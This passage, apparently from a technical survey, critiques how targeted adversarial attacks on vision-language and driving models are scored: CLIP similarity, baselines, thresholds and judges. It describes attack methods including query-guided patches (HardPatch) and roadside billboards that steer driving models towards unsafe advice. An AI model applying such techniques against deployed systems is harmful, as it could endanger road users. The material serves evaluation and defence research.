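Suppose again that an attacker wants a model to describe the dishwashing clip as "a man plays billiards in a bar". Computing the score takes four steps:

1. Give the altered clip to the model and record the output, for example "a man shoots pool".
2. Run the output and the target description through a text encoder, which turns each into an embedding.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
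4. Repeat this for every clip, then either average the scores or count how many exceed a threshold.

Unlike keyword matching, this procedure should give "a man shoots pool" a high score.

Later studies take this procedure from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). In that paper, Zhao, Pang and colleagues paired each photograph with a random COCO caption as the target and added noise across the whole frame, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. They compared each model's answer with the target using five text encoders from CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions.

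Three methods produced the noise. Image-text matching moves the picture's embedding towards that of the target text. Image-image matching moves it towards the embedding of a picture that an image generator made from the target text. The third method starts with image-image matching, then queries the attacked model repeatedly and adjusts the noise to bring its answers closer to the target text. The table gives scores averaged over the five encoders for four of the six models.

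| Model | Clean image | Image-text matching | Image-image matching | With queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

LLaVA scored 0.388 on unaltered pictures, so its score of 0.542 under attack does not show that the attack got more than halfway to the target.

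### Several quantities called "CLIP score"

In the table above, the score measures how similar the output is to the target, so a higher score means a stronger attack. *MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) also reports a CLIP score, but it compares the output under attack with the output for the clean image, so a lower score means a stronger attack. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) uses a score that compares a caption with a picture, and lower again means stronger. An attack that changed the output without bringing it closer to the target would do well on the last two measures. All three studies added noise to still images.

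Scores between a picture and a text also fall in a different range from scores between two texts. Zhao and colleagues compared target texts with pictures that an image generator had made to match them. Even these pictures had an average similarity of only 0.261 with one CLIP model and 0.313 with another. Unrelated photographs scored 0.094 and 0.142. A score of 0.35 would therefore be high for a picture and a text, but low for two texts, even unrelated ones.

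### A scale that does not start at zero

*Chain of Attack* (2024), another study of noise on still images, also uses the score to compare a model's response with the target text. Its supplement reports results for GPT-4o, with cosine similarity multiplied by 100. Responses to clean pictures scored between 33.7 and 48.0 against the target, depending on the encoder. The targets were captions of other pictures, so these scores are roughly what two unrelated descriptions get. A score of 45 would be below the clean level for four of the five encoders and more than 11 points above it for the fifth.

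In the supplement to *Chain of Attack*, the results for the paper's own attack on GPT-4o are less reliable because they match the LLaVA-7B results to the last digit on all five encoders. Two such different models are unlikely to produce identical numbers, so one of the rows is probably a copying error.

A study that measures similarity to the clean output needs a different baseline. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the clean answers, pairing each with an answer about a different picture. The average similarity was 0.406 in one of their two tests and 0.441 in the other. An answer unrelated to its picture should score about the same. The encoder again made a large difference. In the second test, the shuffled pairs scored 0.302 with one encoder and 0.631 with another.

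The top of the scale is uncertain too, because a model may describe the same clean picture differently each time. Zhang and colleagues collected clean answers during the tests of every attack and compared each attacked answer with all of them, which keeps one unusual clean answer from skewing the results for a particular attack. But they do not report how similar the clean answers were to one another, and the size of the effect depends on this. In the first test, their attack lowered the similarity to 0.793. That is 35% of the distance to the shuffled baseline if two clean answers typically score 1 (0.207/0.594), but only 9% if they typically score 0.83 (0.037/0.424).

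For similarity to a target, a simple correction is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

share of possible gain = (attacked score − clean score) / (1 − clean score)

If the clean score is 0.44 and the attacked score is 0.55, the attack achieved a gain of 0.11 out of a possible 0.56, or about 20%. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the attack with queries achieved 25% of the possible gain on LLaVA and 61% on Img2Prompt.

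*BERTScore* (2019) uses the same formula to rescale a measure that compares texts word by word, with the average score of a million random sentence pairs as the baseline. The baseline has to come from texts similar to those being scored, as *RECOM* (2026) illustrates with answers to questions on Reddit. Raw scores for real answers were between 85.3% and 86.6%, but random pairings reached 84.2%. After the standard rescaling, real answers scored 19.8% to 26.6%, and random pairings scored 13.8% instead of zero, probably because Reddit answers have more in common than random sentences from the web.

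Even the corrected score does not measure what percentage of the target's meaning the model's output conveys, because a perfect paraphrase of the target usually scores below 1. An attack could therefore produce the target's full meaning every time and still score below 100%.

### Averages and thresholds

An average of 0.55 can come from very different sets of answers. Every answer might score 0.55 without mentioning billiards, or a fifth of the answers might repeat the target exactly and score 1 while the rest stay at the clean level of 0.44. In the first case, the success rate is 100% with a threshold of 0.5 and 0% with a threshold of 0.6. In the second case, it is 20% with either threshold.

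The choice of threshold is difficult because the score doesn't separate right from wrong cleanly. The supplement to *Chain of Attack* shows captions that models wrote at various stages of an attack. These are the scores of some of them against the target "A close up of a vase with flowers":

| Caption | Score |
|---|---|
| "Rooster in the garden" | 60.5 |
| "A bouquet of flowers in a shop window" | 74.2 |
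| "A girl with flowers" | 74.6 |
| "A picture of flowers on a table" | 76.6 |
| "Flowers in a vase by person" | 80.6 |
| "A close up of a vase with flowers in it" | 99.6 |

A threshold of 60 would accept the rooster, and one of 80 would reject the flowers on a table. The girl scores slightly higher than the bouquet, although the bouquet is much more like the target. Sentences that differ by a negation or in word order can also have high embedding similarity.

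*Chain of Attack* objects to raw similarity as a measure because a rise from 40% to 45% does not show whether an attack worked. It adds a language model as a judge. The table compares the two measures for the image-text and image-image attacks of 2023, which the study reran on several captioning models.

| Model | Attack | Clean similarity | Attacked similarity | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
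| SmallCap | Image-image | 48.1 | 65.8 | 47.1% |
| UniDiffuser | Image-text | 40.2 | 65.6 | 80.2% |
| ViECap | Image-image | 44.2 | 75.4 | 76.6% |
| ViECap | Image-text | 44.2 | 77.0 | 69.3% |

The attacks on SmallCap and UniDiffuser ended at almost the same similarity, but their success rates differ by 33 percentage points. The different clean scores explain only part of this gap, since the attacks achieved 34% and 42% of the possible gain in similarity. On ViECap, the attack with the higher similarity had the lower success rate.

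The judge's success rate is also flawed because it gives partial credit to attacks that don't deliver the target. The judge gives 1 point if the output resembles the target, 0.5 if it resembles neither the target nor the original description, and 0 if it still resembles the original. The success rate is the average of these points, so an attack that made every answer irrelevant but never delivered the target would score 50%. On LLaVA-7B, the study's own attack has a targeted success rate of 14.5%, and it fooled the model in 28.4% of cases, with or without delivering the target. If the 14.5% was calculated this way, only 0.6% of cases were full successes (2 × 14.5 − 28.4), and almost all of the 14.5% is half credit for irrelevant answers. Similarly, for every attack on LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B and GPT-4o, the targeted rate is just over half the share of fooled cases. Removing the half credit narrows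 the gap between UniDiffuser and SmallCap, but their rates are still 64.6% and 42.0%.

Thresholds matter just as much when researchers count keywords. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) uses keywords that people chose for each target picture, and tests noise on still images against recent commercial models. On GPT-6 Astra, its attack succeeded in 69% of cases when a quarter of the keywords had to appear, 50% when half did, and 20% when all did. A language-model judge accepted 60%. The 2023 attack scored low whichever measure was used, and the judge accepted it in at most 3% of cases on any of the three main commercial models.

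A judge can also score similarity from 0 to 1, but its scores aren't comparable to cosines. In *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), the judge compares a model's description of the attacked picture with its description of the target picture. The instructions assign 0.3 to 0.5 to texts with the same general theme, and 0.5 to 0.7 to texts with the same subject but missing details or a different perspective. A score of 0.45 therefore means that the texts share a theme, whereas two unrelated captions can easily have a cosine similarity of 0.45. The paper's best attack, again using noise on still images, had an average score of 0.342 and a success rate of 30.6% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and 0.562 and 63.9% on Claude Opus 5.5.

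### A patch guided by the answers

Similarity can also guide the construction of a patch. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, a method for still images in which the attacker sees only the text that the model returns. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already used queries to refine a patch in *Pandora's Box*, but they wanted a single patch that would work across tasks.

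Most small changes to a patch fail to produce the target description. Without confidence scores, the attacker can use text similarity to tell which of these failures came closer.

HardPatch first looks for sensitive places. It divides the picture into 49 cells, blacks out one at a time and computes

importance = 1 − similarity(answer with the cell blacked out, clean answer)

It then fills the most important cell with random noise, δ, and tries 200 small random changes to it, Δ₁ to Δ₂₀₀. Each change gets a weight φ, which is 1 if the new answer is closer to the target and 0 otherwise. The noise moves in the combined direction of the changes that helped:

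new δ = δ + (φ₁Δ₁ + … + φ₂₀₀Δ₂₀₀) / (length of this sum)

Suppose the current answer scores 0.50 and four changes lead to scores of 0.48, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.61. HardPatch combines the last two changes with equal weight, although the fourth raised the score far more than the third. It discards changes that leave the answer unchanged, so it gets little information from a model whose answers rarely vary.

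After 100 such steps, HardPatch stops if the similarity to the target exceeds 0.8. Otherwise it adds the next cell, up to four cells, or 8.2% of the picture. The untargeted version lowers the similarity to the clean answer and stops when it falls below 0.6.

In the main test, Ai and colleagues attacked four open models on three image collections, with the single word "Unknown" as the target. The tasks were classification, captioning and question answering. Average similarity to the target rose from between 0.37 and 0.52 on clean images to between 0.80 and 0.88 under attack. In the untargeted version, average similarity to the clean answer fell from 1 to between 0.49 and 0.60.

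The search stops when the score reaches 0.8, so averages slightly above 0.8 are expected. The score's growth with the number of cells is more informative. The table averages the results for the four models and three tasks on COCO images.

| Maximum number of cells | Area | Similarity to target | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0% | 0.453 | – |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.655 | 37% |
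| 2 | 4.1% | 0.745 | 53% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.814 | 66% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 0.845 | 72% |

By these averages, one cell is enough for a threshold of 0.6, but a threshold of 0.8 requires three.

It is unclear how often the model answered "Unknown". Ai and colleagues define a targeted success as an exact match with the target, but their search stops at a similarity of 0.8 and their tables give average similarities. The averages were 0.759 on GPT-4V and 0.772 on Claude 3.5, both now old models, so at least some pictures must have scored below 0.8.

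How to read a score also depends on the target. A model might write "Unknown", "I do not know" or "I cannot answer" about any picture it can't make out, so an attack that merely damaged the picture could bring the answer closer to these targets. Damage alone would not explain the averages between 0.78 and 0.85 for the target "Bomb", which are better evidence that the patch can steer the answer.

### What the control patch rules out

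Ai and colleagues tested whether the patch works by hiding part of the picture. They blacked out the cells without adding any pattern.

| Model | Target similarity, blacked out | Target similarity, HardPatch | Clean-answer similarity, blacked out | Clean-answer similarity, HardPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.463 | 0.841 | 0.928 | 0.557 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.478 | 0.845 | 0.909 | 0.538 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.463 | 0.865 | 0.916 | 0.544 |

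The clean answers of these models had average target similarities of 0.43 to 0.45, so blacking out the cells raised the score by only about 0.03, or 7% to 8% of the full rise. Hiding content therefore explains little of the effect. The control doesn't measure the effect of unoptimised noise in the same cells, or how close an attacker could get to the target by trying many random patterns and keeping the best.

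Another test separates the effect of location from that of the pattern. When cells were taken in random order instead of by importance, the average similarity on COCO fell from 0.845 to 0.702. The optimised pattern thus kept about 64% of its effect without the search for sensitive locations.

Some of the reported settings conflict. Ai and colleagues write that the noise replaces the cell, but they also limit it to 16 steps out of 255 in most experiments. If this limits the change to each pixel, HardPatch adds faint noise to a few cells and is not an adversarial patch in the usual sense. They also compare HardPatch with other attacks at a limit of 8 steps, which they say is for fairness, but all six of its scores match the averages from the main experiment to three decimals, so HardPatch may have had the higher limit in that comparison.

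The number of queries is also unclear. With 200 changes in each of 100 steps, a single cell would take 20,000 queries, but the typical total given in the study is 100 to 300. At the study's estimate of 0.1 seconds per query, 20,000 queries would take over half an hour, but the time per attack is listed as 3 to 10 seconds in one table and 2.4 minutes in another. The attack may take far more queries and time than it appears to, or the stated settings may be wrong.

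Whether the attack counts as resistant to defences depends on the similarity threshold. On ImageNet pictures, four defences, including smoothing and JPEG compression, lowered the average similarity from 0.83–0.86 to 0.71–0.79. Every average fell below the 0.8 that the search requires for success, but the scores remained far above the clean level, and Ai and colleagues call the attack robust.

### One score as both objective and measure

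HardPatch and the query-based attack by Zhao and colleagues both search for answers with high similarity to the target, and both papers report that similarity in their results. Some of the gain may therefore come from errors in the measure. Suppose the similarity scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 200 such answers would score about 0.74, although it would be just as wrong as the others.

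Directly optimising a similarity score can push it well above what a true match would get. With one CLIP model, Zhao and colleagues raised the similarity between altered photographs and the target text to 0.576, whereas pictures generated from that text scored 0.261. Noise made by image-image matching reached only 0.239, but it was more effective on other models. They attribute the weaker transfer of the directly optimised noise to overfitting.

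The same can happen when the text changes instead of the picture. *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (2025) gives an example in which CLIP assigned a similarity of 0.34 to a picture and its true caption, which mentions "reaching for the keys". A caption with "accidentally typing an email" scored 0.37.

For LLaVA, adding queries raised the similarity by 0.12 to 0.16 on all five encoders that Zhao and colleagues used. An attack that only exploited one encoder's errors should raise the score much less on the others, so such errors are unlikely to explain the gain. But all five encoders belong to the CLIP family and may share errors.

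Ai and colleagues tried an encoder from outside this family, SentenceTransformer. With it, the average similarities for three models were 0.842, 0.861 and 0.837, compared with 0.835, 0.859 and 0.831 for CLIP. They conclude that the attack is not sensitive to the encoder, but it is unclear whether they changed the encoder in the search, in the scoring or in both. If the search used CLIP and only the scoring changed, the result is strong evidence that the answers moved towards the target. If both changed, each search continued until its own encoder gave a score above 0.8, so similar averages are expected. The closeness of the numbers fits the second case better, since different encoders usually place the same texts at different points on the scale. A clean baseline for SentenceTransformer would help, but they report none.

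Replacing the judge is a similar test. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used two further language models to score the captions from three attacks on still images. The paper's own attack ranked first on all five targets with both judges. The success rates varied more between judges. For one target, a rival attack succeeded in 18.8% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and 25.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Agreement between judges supports the claim that one attack is better than another, but not any particular success rate.

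A stronger test would rely on a measure that the search did not use and that does not depend on embeddings. When the target is as short as "Unknown" or "Bomb", researchers can count the answers that contain the word and compare that count with the one for clean pictures.

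## Differences in meaning that text embeddings miss

A high similarity to the target description is evidence of delivery only if texts with nearby embeddings mean the same thing. In a description of a video, a small change in wording can reverse the meaning or remove the one fact that matters:

| Difference | One description | Another description |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The road ahead is clear" | "The road ahead is not clear" |
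| Roles | "A man hands a cup to a woman" | "A woman hands a cup to a man" |
| Order | "The car brakes before the cyclist turns" | "The cyclist turns before the car brakes" |
| Omission | A long street scene with one pedestrian | The same text without the pedestrian |

Researchers have measured how embeddings handle these differences in meaning, mostly using ordinary sentences and captions of still images. The results for CLIP's text encoder have to be read separately from those for sentence encoders, which learn from pairs of texts.

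### Negation in sentence encoders

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with the headline's negation. People had rated the paraphrase's similarity to the headline at 0.96 out of 1. The table gives the cosine similarities from five of the nine encoders.

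| Encoder | Headline and paraphrase | Headline and negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| mxbai-large | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine encoders gave the negation the higher score, and the ninth gave both the same.

This headline is worse than the typical case. Cao repeated the comparison on sentence pairs that people had rated at least 0.8. On average, the encoders scored the paraphrase above the negation 77.25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a harder test with antonyms, double negations and three options, the average was 58.64%, compared with 33.33% for guessing. One encoder built on a 7-billion-parameter language model reached 81.78%, but another of the same size got only 58.52%.

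Other papers report similar cases. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence that had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "may" changed to "may very well", and 0.98 to a negated version. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the negation of a reference answer was closer to that answer than any other text except the model's actual response.

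Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their similarity is below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Their scores ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, and replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. Faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no threshold would have separated the two groups. The encoder was even worse at distinguishing changed quantities, or "must" weakened to "should", than negation.

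But Frias also shows that tests of this kind make embeddings look worse than they are. Reversing an instruction often takes one word, while a faithful rewrite changes most of the words. In his examples, reversed sentences shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original and full rewrites about 6%, so the test doesn't separate the effect of meaning from that of wording. When he compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The encoder in the audited software still scored at about chance on this balanced test. He used only ten pairs of each kind per task.

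### Negation in CLIP

CLIP handles negation poorly. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had CLIP choose among four captions that differed in what they affirmed or denied. On one collection of still images, it was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. The 3% is far below the 25% expected from guessing because CLIP often picked a caption that denied something clearly visible. "This image does not include a dog" can score high for a picture of a dog because the caption mentions one.

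On video clips, CLIP got 32.1% of the questions right. Further training on millions of synthetic captions with negations raised this to 44.9%, but lowered CLIP's success at ordinary video search from 50.6% to 46.9%. The problem remains in newer versions. In *HANCLIP* (2026), similar fixes raised accuracy from 35.32% to 40.80% for one CLIP variant and from 28.37% to 38.62% for another.

These tests compare a picture or clip with a text. Alhamoud and colleagues also plotted the text embeddings alone, which are more relevant to similarity to a target description. CLIP's embeddings of captions containing "not" overlapped with its embeddings of captions without it, while a sentence encoder's embeddings of the two kinds of caption formed separate groups.

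The word "not" does leave a trace in CLIP's embeddings. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding it moves the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If both embeddings have length 1, a move of that size leaves a cosine similarity of

1 − 0.31² / 2 ≈ 0.95

Text embeddings contain information about negation, but their cosine similarity hardly reflects it. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that CLIP's middle layers encode negation better than its late ones, which suggests that some of this information is lost before the final embedding.

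### Who did it, and what came first

Swapping who does what to whom in a sentence can change the event without changing any of the words. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive sentence about the same event ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active sentence about the reverse event ("The author saved the lawyer"). In four language models, the similarity of the internal representations followed the grammatical form rather than the roles, whereas people's ratings reflected the roles.

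The four models, including BERT and Llama 2, had learned only to predict words, so encoders trained to compare sentences may do better. Some attention heads in these models tracked who did what, but this had little influence on the overall representation.

*Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* gives the example of a photograph of a baby for which CLIP can score "a bed is sitting on a baby" higher than the correct caption.

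*Dynamic Reflections* (2025) tested whether text embeddings capture the order of events, using sentences about coloured squares. For a sentence of the form "A red square appears after a blue square", the nearest neighbour was "A blue square appears after a red square", which describes the opposite order. The two versions with "before" were equally close to the original, although one means the same and the other the opposite. The embeddings behaved largely as if they were made from an unordered list of words.

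Reordering the sentences of a longer text can also change its embedding, even when the meaning stays the same. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) swapped the first two sentences of detailed image descriptions. All four CLIP-type models became worse at finding the right description for a picture, with SigLIP2 dropping the most, by 8.5%. These models rely heavily on the first sentence, which usually sums up the picture. A Video-LLM's answer could therefore score as less similar to the target merely because it opens with a detail.

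### The missing pedestrian

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, and evaluation software commonly cuts off the rest. If two descriptions differ only in a pedestrian mentioned after the cut, the encoder receives the same input for both, and their cosine similarity is exactly 1.

Even within CLIP's token limit, later words have little effect. In *Long-CLIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP captions of increasing length for 200 city scenes and measured how often it found the right match. Beyond 20 tokens, extra detail hardly helped. They attribute this to CLIP's mostly short training captions, from which the model learned little about later positions.

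Detailed descriptions are much longer than CLIP's 77-token limit. Those in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023) averaged 1,279 tokens, so CLIP could process only the first 6%. Such short limits are still common. *Clipstral* (2026) lists several recent encoders with limits between 32 and 77 tokens, and presents one without a fixed limit.

An encoder with a longer token limit can still miss a small detail. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested how well sentence encoders rank 3,024 picture captions, with an average of only 31 tokens, by their match to a short query. For the query "shoe", one encoder ranked a caption about a box with an anti-trample symbol above captions that mention shoes. The encoders' ranking scores were between 76 and 87 out of 100, while people scored 98.

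When the query named a single thing or person, plain word matching beat a small encoder on 40% of queries and lost on 28%, so searching the output for "pedestrian" and its synonyms is a useful addition to an embedding score. The encoder did better on queries with complex conditions, winning on 73%.

Frias tested omission by deleting a condition from an instruction. The audited encoder's scores distinguished these deletions from faithful rewrites no better than chance.

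### Why topic counts for more than structure

CLIP and many sentence encoders learn by contrast. During training, the model receives a batch of matching pairs and has to find the right partner for each item. For one item, the loss is

loss = −log( e^(γ × s₁) / (e^(γ × s₁) + e^(γ × s₂) + … + e^(γ × s_B)) )

where s₁ is the cosine similarity to the right partner, s₂ to s_B are the similarities to the other candidates in the batch, and γ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss falls when the right partner scores higher than the rest.

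Clipstral's training used about 150,000 image–text pairs per step. Most of the wrong captions for a street scene describe something else, such as a cake or a mountain, so the model can rule them out by recognising the topic. "The road is clear" and "the road is not clear" will rarely both be candidates for the same picture, so the model gains little from learning to distinguish them. Alhamoud and colleagues add that CLIP's training captions seldom contain explicit negations.

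The usual test for sentence encoders has the same bias. It compares their scores with human ratings on a scale where 0 means the texts are about different topics and 0.6 means they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. Cao points out that this scale mainly measures topic. It has no value for contradiction, so an encoder can agree well with the ratings and still give a sentence and its negation similar embeddings.

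Giving details more weight can make an encoder worse at other searches. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* reports that training an encoder on keywords from web texts raised its score on the paper's captions from 78.86 to 87.23 but lowered its score on a search test with video titles from 69.91 to 63.82. After the training, the encoder could match "Season 2" but miss the name of the show.

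Cao left the encoders unchanged and gave more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. With weights learned from 200 examples, average accuracy on the harder negation test rose from 59.22% to 73.74%. The embeddings therefore contain a good deal of information that plain cosine similarity does not capture.

### Crowding, and why −1 is not the opposite

The loss above depends only on the differences between similarities, because adding the same amount to every similarity multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. It therefore does not require unrelated texts to score 0, and the embeddings can occupy a narrow part of the space. In Cao's tests, the E5 encoders gave scores of 0.6 to 1 to pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2. Every encoder scored negated pairs between 0.6 and 1.

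Rescaling against a clean baseline, as described in the previous section, spreads out crowded scores but keeps their order, so a negation that scores above a paraphrase before rescaling still does afterwards.

A similarity score near −1 would show only that the encoder places two texts far apart, not that they have opposite meanings. The score can't measure opposite meaning because a sentence can be false in many ways and a direction in space has exactly one opposite. For example, "A man hands a cup to a woman" is false if she hands it to him, if he keeps it, or if he hands her a plate. If sentences describing these three different events each scored −1 against the original, their embeddings would all point in the same direction and have a similarity of 1 with one another. Training also tends to place a sentence and its denial close together, because they share a topic.

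### Raising the score without the content

The failures described so far arise by accident, but an attacker can also search for them. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered a still picture of sunflowers to raise its CLIP similarity to ten texts at once, each giving the title and artist of a famous artwork. Their method can change any pixel, without the tight limit on the size of changes that is usual for full-frame noise. It maximises the average similarity to the ten texts while penalising uneven scores and pixel values outside a set range.

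A picture and a text that match well usually score only about 0.3, but the altered picture of sunflowers scored 0.709 for the "Mona Lisa" and averaged about 0.66 over the ten texts. One picture of sunflowers cannot show ten different masterpieces, so these scores cannot reflect its content. The reported average gain of 42.7% probably means an increase of 0.427 on the cosine scale. A relative gain of 42.7% would imply a starting score of about 0.46, which is higher than a good match normally gets.

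Converting the altered pictures to greyscale lowered their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. Chen and colleagues used this difference to build a detector with a reported accuracy of 91%, but they seem to have tuned its thresholds on the same pictures they tested it on.

*Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* changes the caption and leaves the image or video as it is. A language model rewrites a true caption, and the attempt succeeds if the new caption scores higher than the true one, no longer follows from it, differs by only a few words, and avoids simple tricks such as adding "not". With up to four attempts per caption, a language model trained for the task succeeded on 42.1% of COCO still images against CLIP. It succeeded on 45.6% of MSR-VTT video clips against LanguageBind, a similar model that also handles video.

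These figures measure how often a search finds an error, not how often errors occur by chance. With a single attempt and no special training, the rates were 6.88% and 7.70%. Captions selected to cause errors in CLIP also caused them in SigLIP, another image–text model, in 29.37% of cases.

In both experiments, the attacker directly edits one of the two things being compared. When success is measured by similarity to a target description, the attacker has to get the Video-LLM to write the output. This makes such errors harder to exploit, though a search like HardPatch's could still find some.

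### In defence of the metric

Because embeddings give credit for paraphrases, every encoder beat word matching by about ten points or more in the caption-ranking test above. Embedding similarity also takes little compute, since a small encoder can process each answer once and the result can be compared with any number of targets. The encoders' scores also broadly matched human ratings in Cao's tests, with an average correlation of about 0.87.

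A measure that is often wrong about single sentences can still rank attacks correctly. If two attacks are tested on the same clips and targets, and the errors affect both equally, the errors largely cancel when the average scores are compared. They don't cancel when only one attack searches for high scores, or when one tends to produce answers with the target's words in the wrong arrangement. On ViECap, similarity and judged success ranked two attacks in opposite order.

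How well embedding similarity measures an attack's success also depends on the target caption. If the target is a random caption, the attack usually has to change the topic, which embeddings measure well. Embedding similarity is least informative for some of the most dangerous changes. On a driving clip, for example, the attacker may want "the road is clear" when the correct answer is "the road is not clear". The two share a topic and nearly all their words, so the correct answer could score close to the target before any attack, and a successful attack would hardly raise the score.

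### Entailment tests and questions about facts

In an entailment test, a model classifies one text as following from another, contradicting it, or doing neither. Running the test in both directions can separate cases that a single similarity score mixes together. "The road is not clear" contradicts the target "the road is clear". A street description that mentions a pedestrian entails the same description without the mention, but the reverse does not hold, which reveals the omission.

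An entailment test's error rate depends heavily on the texts. *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* used several entailment models together to check whether a rewritten caption still followed from the original. The models' verdicts matched GPT-4's in over 93% of 1,000 cases. Compared with five human annotators on 50 video captions, the models reached an F1 score of about 0.91. F1 combines the share of flagged captions that had changed in meaning with the share of changed captions that the test flagged. A poor test can still get a high F1 if most captions have changed. If 83% had changed, for example, flagging every caption would also give about 0.91.

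Frias had less success with a single entailment model. On his first set of instructions, it ranked a faithful rewrite above a changed one in 83.1% of comparisons. On a set written separately, this fell to 53.3%, close to chance. The second set had only 30 changed and 10 faithful versions, and the 95% interval runs from 36% to 71%. Anyone who uses an entailment test on Video-LLM output should first check the test by hand on a sample.

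The other approach is to choose questions before the attack, such as "Is anyone on the road?", "Who hands over the cup?" or "Which happened first?", and have a person or a language model answer them from the description alone. "Not mentioned" has to be a possible answer, or an omission will count as a denial. These questions test the facts that matter, but they miss any change that nobody thought to ask about.

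Researchers can also put the questions to the video model, but this adds the model's own errors. *ORDO* (2026) reports results on Vinoground, a test in which the model watches a clip and chooses between two captions with the same words in a different order. Without any attack, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 76.2% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Special training raised these figures to 83.9% and 73.2%. Researchers who use such questions to study an attack therefore also need the model's answers for the clean clip, because Qwen3.5-9B, without the special training, would get about a quarter of them wrong even if there were no attack.

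## One attack under several measures: roadside patches and driving models

Fernandez and colleagues tried to make three driving models describe a road as clear while a pedestrian was crossing it, and recommend turning towards a concrete barrier. They put patches on a simulated bus shelter and billboard, and measured the effect on the models' advice, the objects mentioned and the descriptions as a whole. The measures give different results for which scene is more dangerous and which model is weakest.

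### Two scenes and two target sentences

The tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one forward-facing camera. In the first scene, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses the road. The patch fills a one-square-metre advertising panel on a bus shelter and comes into view at about 30 metres. In the second scene, the car travels at 85 km/h in the right lane of a highway, with a concrete barrier along the right edge. The patch is a two-by-one-metre roadside billboard that comes into view at about 80 metres.

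The three models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, are language models adapted to driving. Each describes what the camera shows and recommends an action, such as braking or keeping the same speed. The attacker can read this text but has no access to the models' internals.

Each scene has its own target sentence. At the crosswalk it is "The driver should accelerate and continue forward because the road is clear", and on the highway it is "The driver should turn right to exit the highway". The attack adjusts the patch to reduce

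loss = 1 − cosine similarity of the output and the target

using CLIP's text encoder. Fernandez and colleagues judge success by the recommended action, not by this similarity. That is an advantage over HardPatch, where one score served as both objective and measure. But they do not explain how they turned free text into an action. If they used the same CLIP embeddings for this step, the attack may have exploited errors in the measure after all.

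The two targets also differ in whether a model can produce them and still mention the hazard. A model that writes "the road is clear" can hardly mention the pedestrian as well. The highway target doesn't include any claim about the barrier, so a model can mention the barrier and still recommend the turn.

### Five measures, several rankings

The table gives results for all five measures. "Unsafe advice" is the share of frames, sampled every half second, in which the model recommends the target action. "Longest run" is the run length defined earlier, averaged over trials. To count mentions, software searches the description for words such as "pedestrian" or "barrier", and the table gives the rates without and with the patch. The last two columns compare descriptions of the same frame with and without the patch, at distances of 10, 20 and 30 metres. Similarity is measured with Sentence-BERT,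 a sentence encoder.

| Scene and model | Unsafe advice | Longest run | Object mentioned | BLEU-4 | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk, Dolphins | 73.1% | – | 92.3% → 21.2% | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Crosswalk, OmniDrive | 71.8% | 6.2 | 89.7% → 34.8% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Crosswalk, LeapVAD | 68.4% | 7.1 | 94.6% → 48.2% | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Highway, Dolphins | 79.2% | 7.4 | 88.5% → 47.9% | 0.24 | 0.59 |
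| Highway, OmniDrive | 75.6% | 6.9 | 91.2% → 58.3% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Highway, LeapVAD | 81.7% | 7.8 | 87.4% → 52.1% | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Over both scenes, the models gave unsafe advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the patch and in 3.8% to 6.3% without it.

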